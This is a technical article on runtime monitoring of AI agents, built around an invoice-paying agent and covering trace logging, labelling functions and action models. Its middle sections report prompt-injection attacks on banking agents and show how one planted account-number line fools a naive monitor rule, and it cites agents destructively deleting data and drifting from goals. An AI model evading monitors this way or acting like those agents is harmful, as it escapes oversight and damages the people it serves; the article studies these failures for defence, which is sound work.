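# Runtime monitoring of AI agents' beliefs, goals and progress

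## What is monitored, and what it is compared with

Runtime monitoring of an AI agent means running a separate program, the monitor, alongside the agent to check for signs that something has gone wrong. An agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out through software tools or a body. The monitor reads the trace, which is the time-ordered record of the agent's observations, actions and their results.

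Reading the trace instead of waiting for the result is useful mainly because results hide a good deal of what happened during a run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computer terminals or analysed biological data. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. In some runs that passed their final check, the agent had done damage along the way. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. These are benchmark runs, so the percentages may not carry over to deployed agents, but the pattern of an early error followed by an apparently good result probably does. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a milder case, in which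 an agent that answers questions about code was run twice with the same prompt and reached the same correct answer through different steps.

### The loop, and an agent that pays invoices

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the agent's loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At step *t* the agent observes the state *s*ₜ and selects an action *a*ₜ. The next state *s*ₜ₊₁ comes from a probability distribution *P*(· | *x*, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *x* is the task prompt. For agents built on language models, the paper defines the state as the interaction history, the text the agent has accumulated so far. This definition is convenient for scoring an agent's steps, but it excludes facts that are missing from the history, which are the ones that matter most for monitoring.

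The *environment state* is what is true of the agent's surroundings at a given moment. A *world model* describes how actions and outside events change the environment. One written form of it is an action model, which lists when each action is possible and what it changes. A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true of the environment now, whether written down or only encoded in its network's activations. The *goal state* is the condition the agent is trying to bring about or maintain, and *progress* is how much of that condition already holds.

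Suppose a company gives an agent ten supplier invoices. The agent can request approval for an invoice, pay it, query the ledger, and report that it is done. Meanwhile, colleagues can grant or withdraw an approval or pay an invoice by hand, and suppliers can cancel an invoice or send the same one twice. These are outside events, meaning changes in the environment that the agent did not cause.

The company's instruction is to pay every approved invoice once and no other. Write *A* for the set of approved invoices and *n*(*i*) for the number of times the company has paid invoice *i*. The goal state is then:

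*n*(*i*) = 1 for every *i* in *A*, and *n*(*i*) = 0 for every other *i*.

This goal combines something to bring about (the payments) with something to keep true (no duplicates, nothing without approval). Progress is the share of *A* for which *n*(*i*) = 1, and it can fall while the agent does nothing. If the agent has paid all seven approved invoices and a colleague approves an eighth, progress drops from 7/7 to 7/8. An agent that stopped checking after the seventh payment would then be wrong about its progress.

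### Three accounts of invoice 7

At 10:02 a colleague pays invoice 7 through the bank's website. The ledger imports bank payments overnight, so when the agent queries it at 10:05, the agent finds invoice 7 listed as approved and unpaid, and prepares to pay it.

A monitor's estimate depends on the data it can read. Suppose a company has paid invoice 7, but its agent believes the invoice is unpaid. If the monitor can read only the ledger, it also estimates "unpaid", so it raises no alarm and the company pays twice. If it can read the bank's payment feed, it estimates "paid" and detects the disagreement before the second payment is made.

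During a run, a monitor checks an agent's belief by comparing it with the monitor's own estimate of the truth. Comparing the belief with the truth itself would be ideal, but the monitor has only its own observations to go on. People can check the monitor's estimate only when they learn the truth some other way, such as through a month-end audit or a test on a simulated ledger whose contents the testers set. Because the estimate may also be wrong, a disagreement doesn't show whether the agent or the monitor is mistaken. Agreement is weak evidence that they are right if both rely on the same stale source.

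In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, Bollig (2026) describes small systems in which an error is invisible to an observer who sees only a projection of each event. In one system, the error always leaves a visible mark two steps later, so the observer can infer it. In another, the mark appears eventually, but with no limit on the delay. In a third, every faulty run looks exactly like a fault-free run, so no observer can tell them apart. The ledger-only monitor's delay is bounded, because the duplicate becomes visible the next morning, but that is too late to help at 10:05. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion, from recorded attacks on agents, that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

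What the agent writes belongs to the agent's account, which is easy to get wrong because the agent's text is so readily available. Ferrando (2026) argues in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that an action is approved is no evidence of approval. The evidence has to be an approval record tied to the right invoice. He also separates an attempted action from a completed effect. For example, a payment request that the bank turns down is part of the history but does not change *n*(7). If a monitor copies "invoice 7 paid" from the agent's message into its own estimate, the two accounts it is meant to compare will agree on that point whether or not the invoice was paid.

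Monitoring goals means comparing the goal the company assigned with the monitor's estimate of the goal the agent is acting on. The company's instruction, rather than any entry in the ledger, determines what the agent should aim for.

An agent can also hold a false belief without having made an error. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. By that rule, the agent that trusted the 10:05 query made no error, but its belief was still false, and the second payment costs as much as one made carelessly. A monitor should therefore flag the false belief, even though someone grading the agent's competence should not count it against the agent.

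### Four faults behind one bad action

The agent might report that it is done when invoice 7 has been approved but not paid. At least four faults can cause this report.

The agent may have a *false belief*. It sent the payment and the bank rejected it, but the agent overlooked the rejection and now believes invoice 7 is paid. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same failure with a shell command. The system denies permission, the agent misses the error, and it keeps issuing commands that depend on a change that never happened. Other people can also cause a false belief, as a colleague would here by saying "7 is sorted, I think". *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) catalogues a failure in which a user loosely describes the state of a device, and the agent closes the task based on that description although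 it had a diagnostic tool available.

The agent may instead have a *changed goal*. It has the facts right, including that invoice 7 is unpaid, but a manager asked at lunch for the batch to be closed by five, and the agent is now pursuing that instead of paying the invoices. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term goal drift for a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall goal. It notes that the resulting actions may be locally reasonable, as closing the batch on time is here.

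The agent may also make a *wrong choice* while its belief and goal are both intact. For example, it writes "invoice 7 is outstanding, pay it next" in its reasoning, but then outputs the final report instead of paying the invoice. *MemGen* (2025) lists this mismatch between reasoning and action as a separate failure type from false belief.

Last, the agent may have a *wrong account of progress*. It knows invoice 7 is approved and unpaid, and it still means to pay everything approved. But it counted invoice 7 as handled when it requested the approval, so its tally stands at ten out of ten and it stops. A tally is strictly a belief too, but it deserves its own category because it needs a different check. Comparing the agent's beliefs about the ledger with the ledger reveals no error because those beliefs are all correct, so someone has to recompute the tally from the goal.

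Separating these faults is useful in practice because each needs a different remedy. Querying the ledger again corrects the false belief, but it doesn't help an agent that already knows invoice 7 is unpaid and no longer pursues the goal. Misreading the fault can make an agent perform measurably worse. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on WebShop, a simulated online store. A fixed warning that the page had not changed got one agent out of a search loop. In a later task, the same warning appeared after the agent had correctly selected its product options, and the agent left the page and lost them. When the paper's system intervened without first checking whether help was needed, average reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent left alone. The direction of this result is unsurprising, but it comes from one small model on one benchmark.

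Actions alone are generally not enough for a monitor to tell the four apart. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats observed behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of choosing, and argues that no simple algorithm can recover both from the behaviour. Failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the agent wanted to fail. People face the same ambiguity. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), subjects explained a stranger's choices without prior information about what the stranger liked, and false beliefs and preferences both ranked high among their explanations.

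Seeing the whole trace helps, but mistakes are still hard to classify precisely. Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort mistakes that human annotators had already located. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.66 on the ten broad families of failure and 0.30 on the exact type. Papers also classify similar behavior differently. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* classifies continuing to search after finding what is needed as goal drift, while Ji and colleagues classify repetition and stalling as progress failures. The four faults are best treated as hypotheses about a bad action, each predicting something different about what the agent would write, query or do next.

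### Checking one run as it happens

Such monitors build on runtime verification, a discipline older than language-model agents. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A monitor, in this account, is a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. If the invoice agent pays invoice 3 a second time, the verdict on the rule "pay no invoice twice" is "violated", and no later action can change it. Until a violation occurs, the verdict is "not yet decided", because the next action could still break the rule. Runtime verification in this sense covers only detection, so blocking a payment or alerting a human is a further step.

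Testing also looks at individual runs, but the tester picks the inputs and compares the system's output with a prediction. A monitor checks runs on whatever inputs arrive in use, including ones nobody thought to test, such as the same invoice sent by a supplier under two numbers. Leucker and Schallhart remark that a monitor left in the finished system amounts to "testing forever".

Model checking tests whether *every* run of a model of the system satisfies a given property, before the system is switched on. If each run is treated as a word and the acceptable runs as a language, a monitor checks whether one word belongs to that language, whereas a model checker checks whether the language of all the model's possible runs lies inside it. Monitoring usually takes much less computation and needs no model of the system.

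Model checking works with language models on small, closed tasks, and when it succeeds, it gives a stronger answer than any monitor can. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a written model of the environment and queries the language model for its action in every state it can reach. It keeps only the successor states that those actions allow and passes the result to a model checker, which returns an exact answer about the safety property. The method requires a full written model of the environment, a finite number of actions per state, and a memoryless agent, which chooses its action from the current state alone.

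The invoice agent breaks most of these. Three yes-or-no facts per invoice (approved, paid, disputed) give 8¹⁰ combinations for ten invoices, about a billion, and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. Model checkers can sometimes handle large numbers of combinations when the structure is regular, but they can't do this with the free text of a supplier's email, which can change what the agent does next, or with an agent whose choice depends on everything it has read since morning. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) adds that the internal reasoning of language models is opaque, which makes formal verification before deployment impractical.

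Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found none that showed model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, where a plan may run to hundreds of actions. Static analysis of workflow graphs is fast, taking under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in one system, but the graph must be fixed in advance, and an open-ended agent plans as it goes. The review rates runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules on such agents, but monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. The review also grades the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low.

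Outside events add a further difficulty, because a proof about the agent holds only under assumptions about everybody else. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, note that nobody can prove such assumptions until the environment is fixed. They propose proving what one can beforehand and monitoring the assumptions afterwards. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes this approach for a road vehicle. A model checker establishes at design time that the vehicle keeps a safe distance, and if another car comes closer than the model allows, the vehicle goes into a safe stop. In the accounts office, an engineer might similarly prove that the agent's payment routine never pays an invoice twice, assuming that nobody else pays invoices. The colleague who uses the bank's website at 10:02 breaks that assumption, and only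 a monitor reading the bank feed at the time can catch it.

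## Recording events and turning them into facts

Building a monitor starts with choosing its evidence, because a source such as a bank feed costs money and someone has to grant the monitor access to it. The invoice agent's monitor could use its own queries to the bank and the ledger, the values the agent's tools return, the agent's written statements, and the activations inside the agent's network. These sources differ in how much the agent can influence them, how much they cost, and what they leave out.

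### Choosing the evidence

The monitor's own queries are the most independent, since the agent doesn't choose what to query or when. Each query needs a read-only credential and a call to an outside system, so a company might have the monitor query the bank before every payment but not after every email. Queries miss anything that changed and changed back between them, and anything that no system stores, such as a manager's spoken approval. Their results are also only as current as the data in the system queried, which is why the ledger still listed invoice 7 as unpaid at 10:05.

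Recording tool return values takes little extra work, because the software that runs the agent's calls already handles them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) puts the recorder between the agent's planner and the program that executes its calls, so the log stays accurate even if an attacker has diverted the agent's planning. The agent still influences what is logged, because it decides what to look up. If it never queries invoice 7, the log will contain no return value about invoice 7. Coverage can also be incomplete. In one of the paper's simulations, calls to three tools that could store a record in a new place were never checked against the rule about where records may go.

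The agent's own statements take no extra work to collect, but they are the least independent source. Activations don't depend on what the agent chooses to write, but reading them requires a probe (a small trained classifier) and access to the network's internals, which a company renting a model through an API normally lacks. Both sources are evidence only of what the agent believes, so neither can reveal the 10:02 payment, which the agent doesn't know about. A sensible default is probably to log every tool call outside the agent, have the monitor run its own query before any irreversible action, and use statements and activations only to estimate the agent's beliefs, for comparison with the facts.

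### A record for each event

*AgentLTL* records the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the sequence for each tool call, which is enough to check rules about order. The checks in the invoice agent example need a little more information, and six fields are enough for them.

| Field | Example | Check that becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:06:14 | Whether the approval was recent enough |
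| Actor | Invoice agent | Whether the agent or a colleague paid, and whether a manager or the agent granted the approval |
| Action | Pay | Whether any payment took place at all |
| Arguments | Invoice 7, amount, supplier's account | Whether the approval was for this invoice and this amount |
| Result | Accepted, with bank reference | Whether the money moved or the bank turned the request down |
| Origin of the data | Account number returned by the 10:03 supplier lookup | Whether the account number came from the supplier register or from the text of an email |

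Of all the fields, designers are most likely to leave out origin. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* compares two runs of a banking agent with the same three kinds of call, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions, and sends money. The legitimate run sends the money to an account that the lookup returned, while the attacked run sends it to an account that appears only in the body of an email. The kinds of call don't distinguish the two runs, and the last call looks ordinary in both.

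Two recording choices can cause errors that go unnoticed. The first is how to record a call that makes several facts true at once. For example, paying invoice 7 settles the invoice and lowers the month's remaining budget. Kekatos and colleagues warn that recording such facts as successive steps makes every rule with a time window inaccurate, because an approval five calls back may appear to be ten steps back. The second is how to handle missing values. Kekatos and colleagues treat a condition on an undefined value as false, so a rule that raises an alarm when "the account differs from the registered one" will not raise it for a supplier with no registered account. It is safer to require that the account *matches* the registered one, since the missing entry then blocks the payment.

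### The labelling function

The record holds events, whereas the company's rules concern facts such as "invoice 7 is approved". A fact whose truth can change over time is a *fluent*, and a *labelling function* is a procedure that reads the trace and returns the fluents that hold at each step. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write it as

*L* : (*I* × *O*)⁺ → 2^*P*

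where *I* is the set of possible inputs to the agent, *O* the set of its possible outputs, (*I* × *O*)⁺ the set of non-empty sequences of input-output pairs, and 2^*P* the set of all subsets of the facts *P*. The function takes everything so far and returns the facts that are now true. In reinforcement learning the usual definition is narrower. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) gives it as a function of one transition: the previous state, the action and the new state. That works when the program can read the environment's state directly, which the monitor of an invoice agent generally can't.

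The whole history matters because most of the facts in the company's rules can't be read from the latest event alone. When the agent pays invoice 7 at 10:06, the event shows only a payment. Whether the invoice was approved depends on an approval at 9:15 and on nobody having withdrawn it since. Whether the payment is a duplicate depends on *n*(7), a count over the entire trace. A manager's "yes, go ahead" approves whatever the agent proposed in the previous message. In practice, the labelling function stores a small summary and updates it at each event, so it doesn't have to reread the trace. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) stores call counts, token totals and remembered argument values in this way. However, errors in the summary persist. If the labelling function mistakes a rejected payment for a completed one, *n*(7) stays wrong at every later step until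 some other evidence corrects it. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes the same problem in learning agents, whose estimates of task progress can diverge rapidly from reality after labelling errors.

Ordinary code, a trained classifier or a language model can compute the labels. Code is the natural choice when the record has a structured field, such as a bank's status code. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it can be consistently wrong. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorted tools into risk classes by looking for keywords in their names. The keywords gave exactly the right class for 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names, and the seven errors were systematic.

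A trained classifier suits free text that recurs in similar forms, such as supplier emails that dispute a bill. It needs labelled examples, but its error rates can be measured. A language model needs no training set and can handle phrasings nobody anticipated, but it requires a model call per step and its errors are harder to predict. Alamdari and colleagues use language models to label events and a logic-based monitor for the reasoning over time. They measured labelling accuracy in three simulated environments. Qwen-7B, a small model, reached 0.98 in a text-based science laboratory but 0.77 in a truck-logistics puzzle, where the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 0.79. These models are no longer current, but the gap between environments is a reason to measure a labeller's accuracy on one's own traces before relying on it.

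Mixing the methods is reasonable as long as the monitor records which method produced each label. In Kekatos and colleagues' system, a definite marking on a document can produce a definite violation, while a match from a text heuristic produces only a "presumed" one. The operator decides in advance whether presumed violations block an action or go to a person.

### How label errors add up

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are sound, but the theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, one that never assigns a false fact and never omits a relevant true one. Small error rates take a monitor a long way from that. If each step has a 1% chance of a wrong label, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong label in 200 steps is

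1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The expected number of errors is two. To reduce the chance of at least one error from 87% to below 5%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 1 in 3,900. Even 1% per step is optimistic, because a step may have thirty labels (approved, paid and disputed for each of ten invoices).

Most labeling errors do no harm, because a label matters only if a rule depends on it at that moment. Under the rule "pay no invoice without prior approval", a missed approval for invoice 4 causes a false alarm if the agent later pays invoice 4, and otherwise has no effect. A false approval is worse because it can hide a real violation. Under "pay no invoice twice", one spurious "paid" label can produce a permanent verdict of "violated". Under "pay every approved invoice eventually", the same label marks the obligation as met, so the monitor stops checking for a payment that never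 happened.

In the keyword study, the list of words that indicated an approval included "ack", for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "slack", so 595 calls that added people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals. Each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Fixing this bug and a similar match on a read-only tool raised detection of successful attacks in the Slack tests from 40.3% to 63.9%. The 595 errors had the same cause, so they were not independent, which is typical of errors in code. When errors cluster, fewer runs contain one than the 87% suggests, but the affected runs can be wrong throughout.

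One remedy is to give an error-prone labeller fewer events to label. If code first picks out the twenty or so events that could be approvals or payments, and the language model labels only those, the chance of at least one error falls from 87% to about 18%, provided the code doesn't discard a relevant event.

Another remedy is more evidence, and here the arithmetic depends heavily on independence. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe a detector by its *sensitivity*, the probability that it reports a fact that is true, and its *specificity*, the probability that it stays silent when the fact is false. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the effect of one positive report:

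odds after = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

In their example, a simulated robot looks for a coffee machine, and 2 of the 108 squares have one. Its detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. A positive report multiplies the odds that a square has a machine by 99, from 2 to 106 up to 198 to 106, which is a probability of only about 65%. Machines are so rare that false reports from the many empty squares are about half as common as true ones. A classifier that scans emails for the occasional withdrawn approval would have the same problem.

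A second positive report from an independent detector multiplies the odds by 99 again, raising the probability to 99.5%. If the second report repeats the first, because both come from the same ledger or the same language model reading the same email, the factor is close to 1 and the probability stays near 65%. Majority voting also depends on independence. If three independent labellers each err on 1% of steps, their majority is wrong on about 0.03%, which brings the 200-step figure down to 6%. Running one model three times with the same prompt usually reduces errors far less. For invoice 7, a confirmation from the bank plus an email from the supplier acknowledging receipt is much stronger evidence than two ledger queries.

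### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* is the most direct test so far of how much of this existing traces support. It replayed records from three public benchmarks without running any agent. AgentDojo contains runs in banking, Slack, travel and office settings, many of them with instructions that an attacker planted in text the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attack chains, in which individually harmless calls add up to a harmful result. R-Judge contains 571 agent records, each labelled safe or unsafe. An existing monitor, MonPoly, checked these records against rules written in metric first-order temporal logic, a language for conditions on particular objects and time limits, such as "someone approved this payment within the last day".

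Five general rules each required an earlier approval for one type of action: destructive actions, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. They flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on agents running GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In banking, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs, so they are useless for blocking payments automatically.

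The paper attributes this to the records. None of 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so "no payment without approval" reduces to "no payment", and a keyword list would give the same verdicts. Better logging wouldn't help, because each run has a single user message at the start and nobody can approve anything later. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which simulated users reply to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain an explicit permission before the agent changes something. Correcting the labels by hand didn't help either, because it raised both detection on AgentDojo, to 79.9%, and false alarms, to 43.9%. The monitor recognised more risky actions but still found no approvals for them. Three other monitoring programs flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly, which makes a bug in the monitor unlikely. But all of them used the same labels, so their agreement isn't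 evidence that the labels are right.

More informative records made a clear difference. For the banking tests, the paper added fields step by step and applied the strictest payment rule that each level allowed:

| The trace records | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Alarms that one planted line cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
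| Also a trusted origin | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also an approval identifier | No data | No data | No data |
| Also time and state | No data | No data | No data |

Recording the recipient let the rule allow payments to accounts that had appeared earlier in the account data. The drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is imprecise because this model had only 25 benign banking runs, but the direction is well supported. Across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the finer rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

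The last column covers attacks on the monitor itself. The naive rule accepts any account number formatted like an official entry, so an attacker can plant a line in that format and the rule will treat the attacker's account as known. The hardened rule accepts a number only if it came back in response to a lookup that the agent actually issued. This change stopped every evasion in the test without affecting detection or false alarms. The two rules behave identically on traces without this attack, so ordinary testing would not show which one a company had installed. An attacker who controls the queried system, or who can forge a matching lookup, would still evade the hardened rule.

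The paper proposes that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the actor, the source of the data, an approval identifier, the state before and after the action, and a mark of how far to trust the source. Rules with time limits remain untested on real agent traces. The paper tests them only on logs written for that purpose, in which the same action passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old.

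Replay has limits that better records wouldn't remove. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier, so there would have been time to step in. But a recording can't show whether stepping in would have worked, because a blocked agent may try a different route. It also can't show how much a false alarm would disrupt a benign task, and nobody reran the benign tasks with the flagged action blocked. Roughly 29% of STAC cases are harmful because of what a message says rather than which calls the agent makes, and rules over structured events can catch these only by flagging the act of sending a message. Most of the unsafe records in R-Judge are of this kind, which explains why the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, against 16.3% of its safe ones.

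## Modelling actions and their effects

The labelling function gives the monitor facts about the present. To detect a fault, the monitor also needs to have expected facts to compare them with, such as which facts should change and which should stay the same when the agent pays invoice 7 and the bank accepts the payment. An action model provides these expectations by specifying when each action is possible and which fluents it changes. Engineers have three well-established notations for such models, and each suits a different part of the monitor's work.

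### Add lists and delete lists

The simplest notation comes from STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. It represents a state as the set of facts that are true, so any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action *a* has a set of preconditions, a set add(*a*) of facts it makes true, and a set del(*a*) of facts it makes false. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, write the state after the action as

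γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

In other words, remove the deleted facts, insert the added ones and copy everything else. A small model of the accounts office might look like this:

| Action or outside event | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays *i* | approved(*i*), unpaid(*i*) | paid(*i*) | unpaid(*i*) |
| Colleague pays *i* by hand | unpaid(*i*) | paid(*i*) | unpaid(*i*) |
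| Bank reverses the payment for *i* | paid(*i*) | unpaid(*i*) | paid(*i*) |
| Manager approves *i* | None | approved(*i*) | None |
| Manager withdraws approval of *i* | approved(*i*) | None | approved(*i*) |
| Agent queries the ledger | None | None | None |

"Unpaid" is a separate fact because preconditions in basic STRIPS can only test whether a fact is in the set. The query has empty add and delete lists because it changes what the agent knows, not the invoices.

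The Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, is the standard file format for models of this kind. A *domain file* holds the actions, and a *problem file* holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. The agent's payment becomes:

```
(:action pay
  :parameters (?i - invoice)
  :precondition (and (approved ?i) (unpaid ?i))
  :effect (and (paid ?i) (not (unpaid ?i))))
```

One template covers all ten invoices. The main advantage is that updating the state takes little computation, only one set operation per event. Existing planners and plan checkers can also read the file.

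The preconditions above suit a planner, which should never plan an unapproved payment, but not a monitor. The bank will carry out a payment whether or not it was approved, and a model that treats unapproved payments as impossible can't predict the state that follows one. A monitor's model should probably list only conditions that would make an action fail, such as an empty bank account, and leave permission to separate rules.

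A payment request can fail, so its effect should depend on the result field of the record. A record of "pay, accepted" adds paid(7), while "pay, rejected" changes nothing. The model should also count payments, because adding paid(7) to a set that already contains it has no effect, which leaves the same state after two payments as after one. PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language, allows numeric fluents, so an accepted payment can increase a count, *n*(7), by one.

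### The situation calculus and the frame problem

John McCarthy's situation calculus, from the 1960s, describes actions in formal logic. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (1998), use a version in which a *situation* is a history of actions. *S*₀ is the empty history, and do(*a*, *s*) is the history *s* followed by the action *a*. Every fluent takes a situation as its last argument, so paid(7, *s*) means that invoice 7 is paid after the history *s*. If a manager approves invoice 7 and the agent then pays it, the history is

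do(pay(7), do(approve(7), *S*₀)),

which one reads from the inside out.

Because every history has a name, engineers can easily state and prove things about runs that haven't happened. They can compare do(pay(7), *s*) with the history in which a colleague pays first, or prove that no sequence of modelled actions leads to a given state. De Giacomo and colleagues use this to state correctness properties for monitors. One such property is that whenever a monitor replaces the rest of a program, the replacement can still finish in an acceptable situation.

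The drawback of using logic is that facts don't persist from one situation to the next by default. Suppose the theory contains the effect axiom paid(*i*, do(pay(*i*), *s*)), which means that invoice *i* is paid in the situation that results from paying it in *s*. Suppose also that invoice 8 was approved before the agent paid invoice 7. It doesn't follow from the axiom that invoice 8 is still approved afterwards, even though this seems obvious, because the theory is equally consistent with every payment cancelling all other approvals.

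McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the *frame problem*. In their example, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call, and the proof that the call is possible needs the extra assumption that people still have their telephones after looking up a number. A theory needs a statement of this kind for nearly every pair of an action and a fluent. With 12 actions and 30 fluents there are 360 pairs. If each action changes 2 fluents, 24 pairs are real effects, and the remaining

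12 × 30 − 12 × 2 = 336

need statements of non-change. Adding a thirteenth action that also changes two fluents requires 28 more.

STRIPS doesn't need these statements because its update procedure copies every fact it doesn't delete. This works for computing the next state, but the assumption that facts persist is built into the program, so nobody can reason about it inside the theory.

### One axiom per fluent

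Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 combined earlier proposals by several researchers. It reorganises the theory around fluents: for each fluent, the engineer lists everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false. In the accounts office, the agent's payment or a colleague's payment by hand makes "paid" true, and a reversal by the bank makes it false. The two effect axioms are

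*a* = pay(*i*) ∨ *a* = payByHand(*i*) → paid(*i*, do(*a*, *s*))

*a* = reverse(*i*) → ¬paid(*i*, do(*a*, *s*)),

where ∨ means "or", → "implies" and ¬ "not".

Next comes an assumption that the lists are complete. If invoice *i* was unpaid and is now paid, one of the two payments happened. If it was paid and is now unpaid, the bank reversed the payment. With ∧ for "and":

¬paid(*i*, *s*) ∧ paid(*i*, do(*a*, *s*)) → *a* = pay(*i*) ∨ *a* = payByHand(*i*)

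paid(*i*, *s*) ∧ ¬paid(*i*, do(*a*, *s*)) → *a* = reverse(*i*).

Provided that no action is both a payment and a reversal, these four formulas are together equivalent to a single *successor state axiom*:

paid(*i*, do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ *a* = pay(*i*) ∨ *a* = payByHand(*i*) ∨ (paid(*i*, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ reverse(*i*)).

The symbol ≡ means "if and only if". An invoice is paid after an action if and only if the action paid it, or it was already paid and the action didn't reverse the payment.

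To check the equivalence, suppose the invoice is paid after the action. If it was unpaid before, the action must have been one of the two payments, by the completeness assumption. If it was already paid, the action can't have been a reversal, because a reversal would have made it unpaid. Either way, the right-hand side is true. Conversely, suppose the right-hand side is true. If the action was a payment, the effect axiom implies that the invoice is paid afterwards. If the invoice was already paid and the action wasn't a reversal, it stays paid, because only a reversal can make a paid invoice unpaid.

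The statements of non-change now follow from the axioms, so no one has to write them. If the manager approves invoice 8, the action is neither a payment nor a reversal, so the axiom reduces to paid(*i*, do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ paid(*i*, *s*). The larger theory needs 42 axioms (30 successor state axioms and 12 precondition axioms) in place of the 336 statements. It also needs axioms stating that different action names denote different actions, which software can generate. Adding a thirteenth action means editing the axioms of the two fluents it changes.

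The saving depends on the completeness assumption. If a supplier can settle an invoice with a credit note but nobody has listed that action, the axiom implies that a credit note can't settle the invoice, and the monitor will keep predicting "unpaid". The title of Reiter's paper calls his solution simple "sometimes". The solution doesn't cover indirect effects (the ramification problem), the open-ended list of conditions that might block an action (the qualification problem) or the wider frame problem that philosophers discuss.

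### Why minimising change failed

Before Reiter's solution, a popular idea was to leave unstated what an action doesn't change, and have the logic prefer interpretations with as few changes as possible. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, showed in the mid-1980s that this can give the wrong answer even in a very short example. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a man called Fred, who dies if the gun is loaded when it is fired.

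In the intended interpretation, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies, so the only change after the loading is Fred's death. In another interpretation, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, the shot does nothing and Fred lives. The only change after the loading is then the unloading. Neither set of changes is a subset of the other, so both are minimal, and the logic doesn't entail that Fred dies.

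The same problem can arise when an agent pays invoices. Suppose a manager approves invoice 7, the agent queries the ledger, and the agent then submits the payment to a bank portal that rejects unapproved payments. A monitor that only minimised change could suppose that the approval lapsed during the query, because the portal would then reject the payment and the invoice would not change from "unpaid" to "paid". The monitor would therefore have no firm prediction about whether the payment should succeed.

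Requiring every change to have a listed cause rules out the odd interpretation. The successor state axiom for "loaded" lists the actions that unload a gun, and waiting isn't one of them. Querying the ledger isn't one of the actions that end an approval, either. Counting changes was the wrong criterion because it gives equal weight to changes that an action explains and changes that nothing explains.

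### Timed events

A monitor's record consists of timestamped events from several actors, some of which arrive late. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, fits this kind of record well. In a common simplified form, Happens(*e*, *t*) means that event *e* occurs at time *t*, while Initiates and Terminates state which fluents an event makes true or false. One general rule then covers persistence:

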